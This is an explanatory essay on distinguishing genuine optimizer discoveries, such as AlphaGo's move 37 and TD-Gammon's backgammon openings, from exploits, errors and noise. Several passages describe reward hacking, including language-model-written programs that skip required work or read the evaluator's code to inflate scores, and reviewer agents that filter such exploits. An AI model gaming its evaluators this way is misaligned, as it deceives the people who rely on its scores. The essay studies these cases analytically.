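# Real optimizer discoveries first taken for errors, and how suspicious to be

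## What can explain a surprising result from an optimizer

An optimizer is a computer program that generates many candidate solutions to a problem and keeps those that score best. Engineers and scientists use optimizers to play board games, shape lenses, steer robots and write code. Occasionally the winning candidate is so odd that the people running the program think it is a mistake, but it later proves sound. At other times the winner looks brilliant but scored well only because of a flaw in the scoring. The people running the program often have to decide whether to use a result before they know which kind it is.

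### Optimizers and evaluators

The score comes from an evaluator, which may be a simulator, a suite of tests, a formula or an answer key. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) uses a legged robot to explain how the optimizer and evaluator work together. Researchers want a controller (the program that drives the robot's joints) that gives a stable gait, so they have the evaluator measure how far the robot walks before it falls. The optimizer starts with a population of random controllers, most of which topple the robot at once. It runs each one, ranks them by distance, makes copies of the best with small random changes, and runs the copies. After many rounds the robots tend to travel much farther than their ancestors. The only information the optimizer receives about walking is each candidate's distance. Computer scientists call this method an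 evolutionary algorithm and the distance measure its fitness function.

Other optimizers produce their candidates differently. Reinforcement learning adjusts a controller by trial and error, making actions that earned a high reward more frequent. Tree search works through possible sequences of moves, mostly exploring the promising branches. More recently, researchers have used language models to propose candidates. *Janus* (2026), a paper on searches in which each evaluation uses a lot of resources, describes two such systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. In both, the model proposes programs, an evaluator measures them, and the results guide the next proposals.

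In all of these designs, the search depends on the evaluator to represent what the designers want, and it rarely does so perfectly. Lehman and colleagues warn that experimenters often overestimate how well their measure captures the success they want.

### Four explanations for a high score

Suppose that the best walking robots so far have managed about ten metres, and the log then shows one at forty. (The figures are invented.)

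The robot may be a *genuine discovery*, a result that achieves what the designers wanted in a way they did not expect. In that case it really does move across the ground, perhaps with a gait no engineer would have designed, and a physical copy would do the same on a real floor.

The result may instead be an *exploit*, which scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator but doesn't achieve what the designers wanted. The DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk. Instead, it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because of a bug in the simulated physics. The flaw can also be in the choice of measure. For example, a tall robot scored on distance moved can raise its score by falling over. Researchers call this kind of behaviour "specification gaming" or "reward hacking".

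A *plain error* is a bad result caused by a bug or misjudgement in the optimizer, not by a flaw in the evaluator. For example, the search program might have saved the wrong controller with the forty-metre score, so the robot on the engineer's screen never walked that far. In a game-playing program, the error is usually a misjudged position, where the program rates a losing move as a winning one.

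Another possible explanation is *lucky noise*. Many evaluators give a slightly different score each time because the simulator randomly varies the ground or the starting posture. If 1,000 robots all have a true distance of ten metres, and their readings follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of one metre, the best single reading will be about thirteen metres, even though that robot is no better than the rest. Noise of this size could not produce a reading of forty metres, but it can easily produce a modest new record.

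Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) faced this kind of noise in *Evolution or Illusion?*, an IBM Research study. They ran three search methods, each driven by a language model, forty times each on a set of optimization tasks. In one task, the programs had to order 100 transactions to finish the whole batch quickly, and the evaluator drew a random workload for every evaluation. The researchers therefore scored each run's best program again before comparing methods. They also point out that when individual runs are noisy, the best score rises with the number of runs, so a record means little unless one knows how many runs were made.

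The same task also produced an exploit, in which one method returned a program that scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Oved and colleagues traced the score to the validity check, which confirmed that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule but not that all 100 were there. The program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. Two of that method's forty runs ended this way. A second method's best program was harder to spot, because it dropped about 45 transactions in one workload but completed two other workloads in full. It scored only 13 per cent higher than the best program that scheduled every transaction. An exploit can therefore look like an ordinary improvement, and investigating only sensational scores would have missed this one.

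Rerunning a candidate on the same evaluator with fresh random conditions usually exposes lucky noise, as well as plain errors such as using the wrong file. It doesn't expose an exploit, because the flaw is still there and the candidate scores just as high. Detecting an exploit takes an *independent check*, a test that does not share the evaluator's code, data or assumptions. Building the robot and putting it on a floor is one such check. A second simulator is a weaker one, since its programmers may have simplified friction in the same way.

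### Why a discovery and an exploit look alike

From outside, a discovery and an exploit are both unexpected and both score well, so neither feature helps to tell them apart. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is part of the experimenter's subjective experience. A forty-metre robot is surprising because of what the engineers believed about robots, and those beliefs could be wrong whether the robot is a discovery or an exploit. The score is no better a guide, because an exploit is by definition something that the evaluator scores too highly.

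Krakovna and colleagues argue that both kinds of result come from the same inventiveness. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down. They compare this with move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in its game. On their account, an unexpected solution is welcome when the stated objective matches what the designers want, but the same kind of search produces results like the flipped block when it does not. They place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

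That concession is about the general case, but a test on a real floor will often settle the matter for a particular robot. Some cases still stay disputed when all the facts are known, because whether a result is a genuine discovery depends partly on what the designers wanted, and designers do not always know this in detail beforehand. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a researcher who uses video games only to test learning algorithms may not care whether the program wins through a loophole, while someone who wants blocks stacked cares a great deal. Lehman and colleagues listed one robot's way of moving without putting its feet on the ground as a legitimate solution. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that Lehman and Clune co-wrote, calls the same gait an exploit.

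Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification, where a weaker one would have missed it and stayed closer to the intended solution. An engineer who switches to a stronger optimizer but keeps the old evaluator therefore has reason to expect more surprises, both real discoveries and results that exploit errors in the evaluator.

### False rejection and false acceptance

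A *false rejection* is discarding or overriding a genuine discovery, as when an engineer deletes a robot that really can walk forty metres. Overriding means that a person overrules one of the optimizer's choices while the optimizer stays in use. A *false acceptance* is adopting an exploit or a plain error as if it were a genuine discovery, for instance by ordering parts for a robot that can only slide across a faulty simulated floor. Adopting a merely lucky candidate usually does less harm, since that candidate is ordinary rather than broken.

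With the same evidence, guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. An engineer who distrusts every odd result will build few robots that slide instead of walking, but will also delete some designs that work. How much distrust is reasonable depends in part on the *base rate*, the share of surprising results from a given source that prove genuine. If one in twenty surprising robots from a simulator turns out to walk, the base rate is 5 per cent, and an engineer should start out doubtful. It also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. That harm and the effort of further checking determine a sensible *suspicion threshold*, which is how likely a result must be to be genuine before anyone accepts it.

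### Why false rejections seldom enter the record

A false acceptance has a fair chance of being discovered, because someone may build the robot and find that it does not walk, or another team may reuse the evaluator and find the flaw. *AgentDiscover* (2026), which presents a coding agent that directs its own search for algorithms, reports that several evaluators from earlier work were open to reward hacking, and the researchers corrected them. A false rejection usually goes unnoticed. If an engineer deletes a robot design that would have worked, nobody builds it and nothing later shows the mistake, so the only false rejections known today are those that somebody re-examined.

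Sometimes that second look happened by accident. Lehman and colleagues tell two stories about Aevol, a program that simulates the evolution of genomes. A master's student named Frénoy noticed that certain costly genes survived by overlapping with vital ones. He took this for an uninteresting artifact of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature. Carole Knibbe, a doctoral student, thought a link between mutation rate and the size of the non-coding part of the genome was trivial until a bioinformatician she ran into in a corridor told her it was a scoop. Both findings were about biology rather than engineering, and Knibbe accepted that hers was true but doubted its importance. Without the chance remarks, either finding might have been overlooked.

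Publishing habits also keep some surprising results out of the record. According to Lehman and colleagues, many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a paper, and the surprising behaviour was often irrelevant to the research question or got in its way. Papers also tend to present only the final successful experiments, and reviewers often penalize authors who do otherwise. A team that assumed an odd result was a bug and changed the setup would normally leave no record of it.

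Some recent systems produce more candidates than people can read, and reject some of them automatically. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), the researchers read programs that a language model had written for a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast. Some of the programs searched the running code for the evaluator's own functions and used them to pick a high-scoring answer. Genuine programs scored at most about 0.01, while the hacked ones typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers filtered out everything above 0.015. This was reasonable given what they had read, but the filter would also remove a genuine program that beat the known ceiling by more than 50%, and nobody would know unless someone read the discarded code.

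*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a more discriminating filter. In its system, Vesper, a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper then excludes suspected exploits from breeding. This is sensible because a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and fill the population with copies of itself, which makes the rest of the search worthless. But when the second agent wrongly rejects a candidate, the search also loses any improvements that candidate's descendants might have brought, and this loss is easy to miss.

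### What the 2018 collection can and cannot supply

The main historical archive of surprising optimizer results is the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Before it, such stories had mostly spread by word of mouth, at conferences and in laboratories. The organizers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in digital evolution, the field that runs evolutionary processes inside computers, and chose 32 from 90 submissions. The contributors of the selected stories became co-authors, so the accounts are largely first-hand.

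The collection has four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the measure did not match the aim, and "unintended debugging" covers cases where evolution exploited faults in software or hardware. Most of the exploits are in these two. The third, on results that exceeded the experimenters' expectations, contains what the authors call legitimate solutions, including some the experimenters had thought impossible. The fourth covers digital organisms that came to resemble living ones in unexpected ways.

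The paper arranges its stories under 27 headings, and eight of these, about 30 per cent, are in the category of legitimate solutions. That figure is almost useless for judging the next surprising result from an optimizer, because of how the stories were collected. Someone had to be surprised by a result, investigate it, remember it, see the call for stories and think it worth sending. The organizers then picked what they call a "greatest hits" selection. Discoveries that someone deleted as bugs could not get in, and neither could exploits that nobody has yet noticed. The paper does not claim to measure frequencies. It suggests that a mismatch between the intended and the actual measure is probably the most common source of surprise, and it proposes a survey of practitioners as future work. Even that survey would measure how often researchers are surprised, not how often the surprising result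 is sound.

Later collections favour exploited loopholes more openly. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new. They had publicly asked for surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave hacked reward functions and loopholes among their examples. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 cases by 2020 for a list devoted to specification gaming. These sources show that both kinds of result occur with many different optimizers, and they are good evidence of how each kind comes about.

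To estimate a base rate, someone would have to log every surprising result from one source and investigate each one, including those that looked like obvious bugs. Oved and colleagues came close to this for one kind of exploit. They kept records of all forty runs and could report that two ended in the one-transaction trick. That 5 per cent rate applies only to one search method, one language model and one faulty validity check, and repairing the check would change it.

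## AlphaGo's move 37, and the strange moves that were real errors

Board games leave little room for exploits. The designers of a Go program want it to win under the rules, so a program that wins in an unexpected way has done what they wanted. A strange move is therefore usually either a discovery or an error, in which the program has misjudged the position. But the rules only score the whole game, so until it ends, players, commentators and programs can only estimate whether a particular move was good.

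In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. During the match it played the best-known strange move by any optimizer, as well as strange moves that were mistakes and at least one that is hard to classify.

### The shoulder hit in game two

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In game two, on 10 March, Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo, playing Black, used move 37 to place a stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line, towards the centre. Players call this a shoulder hit because it presses the other stone down towards the edge.

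Go teachers tell students to take the corners first, then the edges, because the edge of the board already serves as a wall. A shoulder hit normally presses on a third-line stone, which leaves the opponent only two lines of territory underneath. If the stone is on the fourth line, the opponent can push along that line and keep three. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay written between games two and three, describes the author's first impression that move 37 was a beginner's move that let Lee firm up the whole right side. The three outermost lines hold 192 of the board's 361 points, so giving them away for little in return is a serious matter.

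According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank (9 dan) who was commentating in English, first thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly. His suspicion was sensible because Aja Huang of DeepMind was transferring AlphaGo's moves to the real board (British Go Association, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, 2016), and a stone misplaced by one line would have looked equally odd.

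Retellings often quote Redmond as saying "I thought it was a mistake", though other accounts attribute the words to Garlock. In a recap recorded for the American Go E-Journal the next day, Redmond said that the move "really took me by surprise" and that he was pretty sure it had surprised Lee too. He did not say there that he had judged it a bad move. The popular version has since grown to include more than one commentator. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that "professional commentators initially thought it was a mistake". There is only weak support for the plural. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread about game two, one player had seen comments that a move had made the Chinese professional Gu Li and others laugh, and asked whether it was move 37.

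Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply. He felt he had to defend the area above the right side, so he did not push along the fourth line to secure that side. Late in the game, AlphaGo forced his territory on the right back by two lines.

Opinion turned within a day. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post dated 10 March, Kierulf (2016) called the shoulder hit creative because it supported an earlier probing move. AlphaGo had played that probe at move 15, though players usually save it for much later. Move 37 helped to make it work, eventually giving Black ten points of territory there. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that Lee told the press conference AlphaGo had played "a near-perfect game". By the next day Redmond was calling the game exquisite.

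The doubt about move 37 did not harm DeepMind, since nobody who doubted the move could change it, but it may have hurt Lee. He played the last quarter of the game with one minute per move, and the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk thought that mistakes under this time pressure had caused the defeat. The time Lee spent on move 37 was only part of the reason he ran short.

AlphaGo's win is weaker evidence that move 37 was good than the move's fame suggests. Hassabis calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* denies that the move won the game and cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Redmond also thought Lee had a good chance until the middle game. But Lee said he never felt he was leading, and the American Go E-Journal reported Hassabis as saying that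 AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, while professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. A player can win after a mediocre move, so the result shows only that move 37 did not lose the game.

A better check came three years later, when AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a Go program from outside DeepMind. It found that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo learned by methods like AlphaGo's, so the two programs could make the same mistake. But KataGo didn't play in the game, and its agreement is evidence about the move itself rather than the other 210 moves.

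### What the one-in-ten-thousand figure measures

Accounts of move 37 usually mention a probability of one in 10,000. According to DeepMind's post after the match, which History of Information reproduces, this was the chance that a human would play the move, not an estimate of how likely the move was to win. Redmond's version, in which a programmer looked in the files and found that "the possibility of playing that move" was about that low, can make it sound as if AlphaGo had taken a wild gamble.

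AlphaGo computed those two things separately. Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who worked on the program, explained the design in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. One neural network, the policy network, learned to imitate the preferences of human experts and gave each possible move a probability. A second, the value network, learned to predict the chance of winning from a given position. A tree search combined the two, using the policy network to decide which moves to explore first, following each through possible replies, and evaluating the positions it reached.

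The human-like preference fades as the search goes on. To choose what to examine next, the search adds a bonus to each move's average result so far. The bonus is proportional to *p*/(1 + *n*), where *p* is the policy network's probability for the move and *n* is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose that a conventional move has a probability of 20 per cent and an odd one has 0.01 per cent. (The 20 per cent is invented.) At the start, the conventional move's bonus is 2,000 times as large. Once the search has tried the conventional move 1,999 times and the odd one not at all, both bonuses are the same:

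0.20 / (1 + 1,999) = 0.0001 / (1 + 0) = 0.0001

If the conventional move's results are poor, the search may explore the odd one even sooner. From then on, the choice depends mostly on how the search evaluates the positions after each move. If those after the odd move look better, the search keeps returning to it, and it can overtake the move that a human would have chosen. Redmond described this as an outside observer when he said that move 37 had been on the edge of AlphaGo's search before the program promoted it.

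AlphaGo's two ways of judging a position could also give different results. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, used DeepMind's technical paper to show that AlphaGo relied partly on the value network and partly on playing quickly to the end of the game. These quick playouts used a simple policy trained on human positions, so Bailey inferred that the high value of move 37 must have come from the value network, which had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself. She also doubted that the move was inevitable, because the search samples moves at random and she found nothing in the paper to guarantee that it tries every legal move even once. On her reading, AlphaGo could easily have played something ordinary, and nobody would have known that it had missed move 37.

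The one-in-10,000 probability that a human would play the move was a reason to look closely at it. It showed that AlphaGo's choice departed from human tradition, but not which of the two was wrong. Most moves that strong humans almost never play are bad, and if AlphaGo had picked one of them at random, it would almost certainly have been a blunder. But AlphaGo started with a strong bias against the move and chose it only after looking ahead.

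DeepMind gave the same one-in-10,000 figure for Lee's move 78 in game four of the match. The move won the game, but Redmond soon came to think it was unsound.

### Game four: a real error that looked like more of the same

AlphaGo had a strong position for the first half of game four, on 13 March. Lee then played move 78, a wedge between black stones in the middle of the board. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running report on the match, called the move brilliant and said that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79. Lee won after 180 moves.

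By then, spectators had seen three games in which baffling moves by AlphaGo had turned out well. *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, a news report on the game, says commentators wondered whether the latest ones were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work. They were mistakes. The report quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87". He later clarified that the error had come at move 79 and that the program only detected it at move 87. AlphaGo had played moves 81, 83 and 85 based on an estimate that was too high.

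This was a plain error, but its cause was hard to establish. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that senior members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand the fatal move the next day, after going over the key points with Redmond on Sunday night and again at breakfast. Redmond had called move 78 brilliant, but he was now convinced that it "didn't actually work". But one poster in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie, another leading Chinese professional, had found continuations that favoured Lee.

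If Redmond was right, a correct reply existed and AlphaGo failed to find it. Maddison confirmed that the program had not predicted Lee's move, but thought it was hard to say which weakness had led to the loss. AlphaGo gave move 78 a low probability, and a search guided by human-like preferences spends little computation on moves it rates as unlikely, so the program had probably not searched far into the wedge before Lee played it. That would explain why AlphaGo allowed the position, but not why it answered badly at move 79, when the white stone was already on the board.

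After the game, DeepMind said that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone" and that this was why it had come to Seoul (quoted in beSUCCESS). It did not claim that the moves were deep strategy.

### Game five: the group that died

In game five, on 15 March, AlphaGo made an early move that, according to Google's report, "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". The report doesn't identify the move or settle whether it was a mistake. In the same report, Redmond says move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four.

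The fullest account came six months later, in September, when DeepMind published detailed commentaries by Fan Hui, the first professional to have played AlphaGo, with analysis by the Chinese professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang (American Go E-Journal, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, 2016). In *Challenge Match*, Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016) place the trouble ten moves later than Redmond did, in the fight that followed move 48. AlphaGo, playing White this time, had a group of stones that Lee was trying to capture. After move 57, many live commentators had already found a continuation that would have given Lee serious problems. AlphaGo instead played move 58, Lee answered, and the white group died.

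Fan looked at the program's records to see whether this was a second collapse. He found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had hardly changed, whereas in game four the program had been confused. He called the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to secure the win. But White was not behind. In certain lines White could still bring the dead stones back to life. Because of that threat, Lee could not refute move 60 in another part of the board, which would have failed earlier. AlphaGo's estimate rose from 56 per cent at move 26 to above 70 per cent by move 68, and reached 92 per cent at move 144. Lee resigned after 280 moves.

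Fan suggested only that this may have been the compensation White was looking for. AlphaGo's estimate is also less reassuring than it seems, because its estimate had been wrong for eight moves in game four. The number would have stayed the same straight after move 58 whether the sacrifice was sound or AlphaGo had missed a disaster. The rest of the game is better evidence, because Lee never got the lead back. Move 58 was most likely an inferior move rather than a discovery like move 37, but it left AlphaGo in a winning position and so was a smaller error than move 79.

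### Whether anyone could have told them apart at the time

The public could see AlphaGo's moves but not its statistics. Those were available in Google's technical room, where David Silver of DeepMind had looked at them during game one, according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. The statistics could have shown that the program rated move 37 highly, but that would not have been enough to tell whether the move was good, because at move 79 they would have been just as favorable and wrong.

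The doubters' reasons differed in quality, though, and an observer could have noticed this. The immediate objection to move 37 was that it broke a general rule about the edge of the board. No account from that week describes a reply by Lee that refuted the move. In game five, the commentators worked out a specific continuation that was better for White than what AlphaGo played. They were right about that and misjudged only how much it mattered to the rest of the game. A concrete line of play is better evidence of an error than a departure from custom, because other players can examine it move by move.

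In game four, the best human analysts needed a night to work out that Lee's winning move might have had an answer, and they still did not agree. During play, a careful observer could have said that move 37 was unrefuted and that move 58 looked locally wrong. There was no reliable sign that move 79 was an error until AlphaGo's position collapsed. The reasonable course for spectators was to suspend judgement on all three moves, since they lost nothing by waiting.

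### Testing a disputed move with rollouts

Backgammon players had found a more systematic way to settle such arguments two decades earlier. Two players each race fifteen checkers in opposite directions around a board of 24 spaces, called points, moving by the roll of two dice. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start. A normal win scores one point, and larger wins, called gammons and backgammons, score two and three.

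Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that for thirty years nearly all experts had played the 1 in opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 by moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, a move called slotting. The player hopes to cover the lone checker next turn and own a valuable point, but 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it first. The alternative, splitting, moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point.

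TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM, preferred splitting. It was a neural network that had learned by playing against itself, and it estimated the average number of points a player could expect from any position, which backgammon players call equity. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an article on the program that included a test of the two plays by a method called a rollout. It works as follows:

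1. Set up the position that results from each play, one after slotting and one after splitting.
2. From each position, let a program play both sides to the end of the game with random dice.
3. Record the result as plus or minus one, two or three points.
4. Repeat this thousands of times with new dice and average the results for each position.
5. Compare the averages, allowing for the luck of the dice.

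The last step needs a standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray from its true value by chance. If single games vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* games has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025), which describes experiments from the 1990s, gives an uncertainty of about 0.02 points for an average of 5,000 games. That implies *s* is about 1.4.

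With 10,000 games for each play, each average has a standard error of 1.4/100, or 0.014 points. The difference between two independent averages has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.02. If splitting came out 0.10 points ahead, the gap would be five standard errors, and luck would be a very poor explanation. If it came out 0.01 ahead, the gap would be half a standard error, and the players could conclude almost nothing from it.

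Tesauro and Galperin say that candidate plays often differ by about 0.01 points, and that separating them takes on the order of 10,000 trials or more for each. On the figures above, a gap of 0.01 would reach two standard errors only after about 157,000 games for each play. Using the same dice for both positions can reduce that number, because some of the luck cancels out.

The other weakness is that the program playing out the games can make mistakes, which the standard error does not cover and more games do not remove. Suppose, with invented figures, that slotting is really 0.01 points better, but the program plays the positions after a slot badly and loses 0.03 points on average as a result. The rollout will then settle on splitting as 0.02 points better, and a million extra games will only make the wrong answer look more certain. When TD-Gammon both recommends a play and conducts the rollout,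 the rollout is not an independent check, because the same misjudgement can affect both.

Tesauro acknowledged the concern in principle but thought it mattered little in practice. Players had done rollouts for years with Expert Backgammon, a commercial program of only intermediate strength, and by general agreement the results were reliable for most normal positions without too much contact between the two sides. In the opening, however, the two sides are still very much in contact. He said experts were willing to trust rollouts by TD-Gammon, a far stronger player, virtually all the time.

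The experiments with Galperin give this some support. A weak network lost an average of 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, but only 0.01 when it chose each move by running rollouts in which it played both sides. Rollouts by a bad player pointed to good moves, on average. Tesauro explained a similar puzzle by arguing that a network makes similar errors in similar positions. TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but two candidate plays usually lead to similar positions, so most of the error cancels when they are compared. This reasoning is less reassuring when the two plays lead to different kinds of game, as a bold slot and a quiet split may.

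Tesauro and Galperin graded moves on about 800 test positions using rollouts by TD-Gammon. One player cut its errors by a factor of 6.6, the best ratio in the experiment, but they told readers to be "somewhat suspicious" of that figure because the player used the same network as the rollouts.

### How far the programs changed expert play

Tesauro wrote that after Robertie's article, a few top players tried splitting, had some notable tournament successes and attracted followers. By 1995, he wrote, almost all players chose splitting and slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments, which would mean that experts abandoned a thirty-year habit in about three years.

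The tournament successes alone cannot have proved much. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points per game, the average of 100 games is uncertain by 0.14 points, far more than most opening plays are worth. The statistical evidence came from the rollouts, and the tournaments mainly showed that good players could split without disastrous results.

It is also debatable how much credit TD-Gammon deserves for changing the way experts thought. The account of the change in openings comes from Tesauro, who wrote the program and gives no count of tournament games. He notes that experts had already discarded many firmly held beliefs over the previous twenty years. Rollouts with weaker software were also in use before his program became well known. The two leading players who studied TD-Gammon differed on how far it surpassed human play. Robertie credited it with improving on top human play in at least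 a few cases. Kit Woolsey, an analyst whom Tesauro ranks among the ten best players of the time, checked dozens of its games with rollouts and concluded that it generally judged positions better than he did. But he found its technique weaker than a human's in some simple positions where a player can calculate the answer.

The first reports that AlphaGo was changing how people thought about Go came during the match. The Korean professional Song Taegon said after game four that people had begun to rethink moves "previously regarded as undesirable or bad", and Redmond expected AlphaGo to become a huge study tool once professionals could use it at home. These were impressions and hopes rather than measurements of how anyone's play had changed. "Move 37" also became a standard comparison for surprising results in other fields. DeepMind has applied it to AlphaDev's sorting code, among others.

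In the final of the 1988 backgammon World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4. He hit an enemy checker with two of his four moves and used the other two to build a block on his 7 point. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon made the same hit but moved its two rear checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. By traditional thinking this was wrong on two counts, because it gave up a better defensive position and passed over a better block. In TD-Gammon's rollout, its own play came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, and Tesauro reports that most experts were willing to accept the result. He and Galperin estimated that the best human players lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per decision on their test positions. If the rollout was right, a play that nobody present had questioned lost more than ten times as much as a top player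 loses on an average decision.

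## Evolved solutions the experimenters had thought impossible

One team that suspected an exploit was working on a problem small enough for a computer to check every case. They ran the complete check and found nothing wrong. Backgammon players can't work through every continuation of a disputed play, so they sample a few thousand instead.

### The program with too few rules

Babak Hodjat tested EC-Star, a platform that spreads an evolutionary search over many computers, on the multiplexer problem. In this standard exercise, a program must pick one bit (a 0 or a 1) from a row and output it. According to Lehman and colleagues, EC-Star returned solutions that the team believed had too few rules to do this correctly.

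The team suspected an exploit, with good reason. A loophole is often simpler than the real task, so a very short program may skip the work. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the sorting program return an empty list, which the tests scored as sorted.

Hodjat's team ran the suspicious solution on every possible input, expecting to expose a bug in the fitness calculation, but the solution gave the right answer every time. The confused experimenters found the explanation only when they examined the code. EC-Star's logic engine evaluated rules in a fixed order, and the solution relied on that order for part of its computation.

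Hodjat is a co-author of the collection, so the account is first-hand, but it is brief and omits the date, the number of rules, the size of the multiplexer and how long the confusion lasted.

### How order can replace conditions

The input to a multiplexer consists of *u* address bits followed by 2^*u* data bits. The address bits, read as a binary number, identify which data bit is the correct output. With two address bits there are four data bits, so the input has six bits: A1, A0, D3, D2, D1 and D0. If the address is 10, binary for 2, the correct output is the value of D2.

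*Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Liang, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2023) describes the kind of rule that EC-Star evolved in the paper's multiplexer experiments. Each rule has conditions on the input bits and an action that names the data bit to output. The table shows two ways to solve the six-bit problem with such rules. In the left column, the engine may read the rules in any order, so each must be correct by itself. In the right column, it starts at the top and stops at the first rule whose conditions the input meets.

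| Unordered rules | Ordered list |
|---|---|
| If A1 = 1 and A0 = 1, output D3 | If A1 = 1 and A0 = 1, output D3 |
| If A1 = 1 and A0 = 0, output D2 | If A1 = 1, output D2 |
| If A1 = 0 and A0 = 1, output D1 | If A0 = 1, output D1 |
| If A1 = 0 and A0 = 0, output D0 | Otherwise, output D0 |

The unordered rules contain eight conditions and the ordered list only four. The second line of the ordered list looks wrong because "A1 = 1" also fits the address 11, for which the answer is D3. But the first line has already given the output for that address, so the engine never reaches the second, which therefore doesn't need the condition "A0 = 0". Swapping the first two lines would make the program output D2 for the address 11. That address occurs in 16 of the 64 possible inputs, and D2 differs from D3 in half of them, so the program would be wrong on eight inputs.

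Ordering the rules can also reduce the number needed. For systems in which a rule outputs 0 or 1 directly, *Exploiting generalisation symmetries in accuracy-based learning classifier systems* (2014) gives the most general rules for the 20-bit multiplexer, each of which fixes the four address bits and one data bit. The same approach to the six-bit problem takes eight unordered rules, two for each data bit, with one for the value 1 and one for the value 0. An ordered list needs only the four rules that output 1, followed by "otherwise, output 0". Anyone who had worked out that eight rules were necessary would think a program with five was missing some cases. These lists are only illustrations, since Lehman and colleagues don't print the program that EC-Star found.

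Hodjat later helped design a system that uses rule order deliberately. In *EVOTER*, Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen (2022) describe rule sets that the computer reads in order. In some tasks, it carries out only the first action that applies. Each set ends with a default rule, and one kind of mutation changes the order of the rules. They report that evolution often settles on the most common action as the default and then refines the other rules to handle exceptions.

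Hodjat's compact multiplexer program was a real discovery, because the task was to produce the right output on EC-Star and it did so for every input. It would stop working on an engine that read the rules in a different order. Researchers can test for this kind of dependence by changing the order and rerunning the program. *Discrete Dynamical Genetic Programming in XCS* (2012) reports such a test on an evolved rule for the six-bit problem, a small network whose parts updated one at a time in random order. The researchers ran it on all 64 inputs, then again with all the parts updating at once, and it remained accurate. Hodjat's program would presumably fail a similar test, but that would matter only to someone who wanted to use it outside EC-Star.

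### When testing every input is feasible

A multiplexer with *n* bits has 2^*n* possible inputs, so each extra bit doubles the time needed to test them all. The times below assume a computer that tests a million inputs per second.

| Total bits | Address bits | Possible inputs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | less than 0.0001 seconds |
| 11 | 3 | 2,048 | about 0.002 seconds |
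| 20 | 4 | 1,048,576 | about 1 second |
| 37 | 5 | about 137 billion | about 38 hours |
| 70 | 6 | about 1.2 × 10^21 | about 37 million years |

A thousand computers would finish the 37-bit test in under three minutes, but even 100,000 would need more than 370 years for the 70-bit test.

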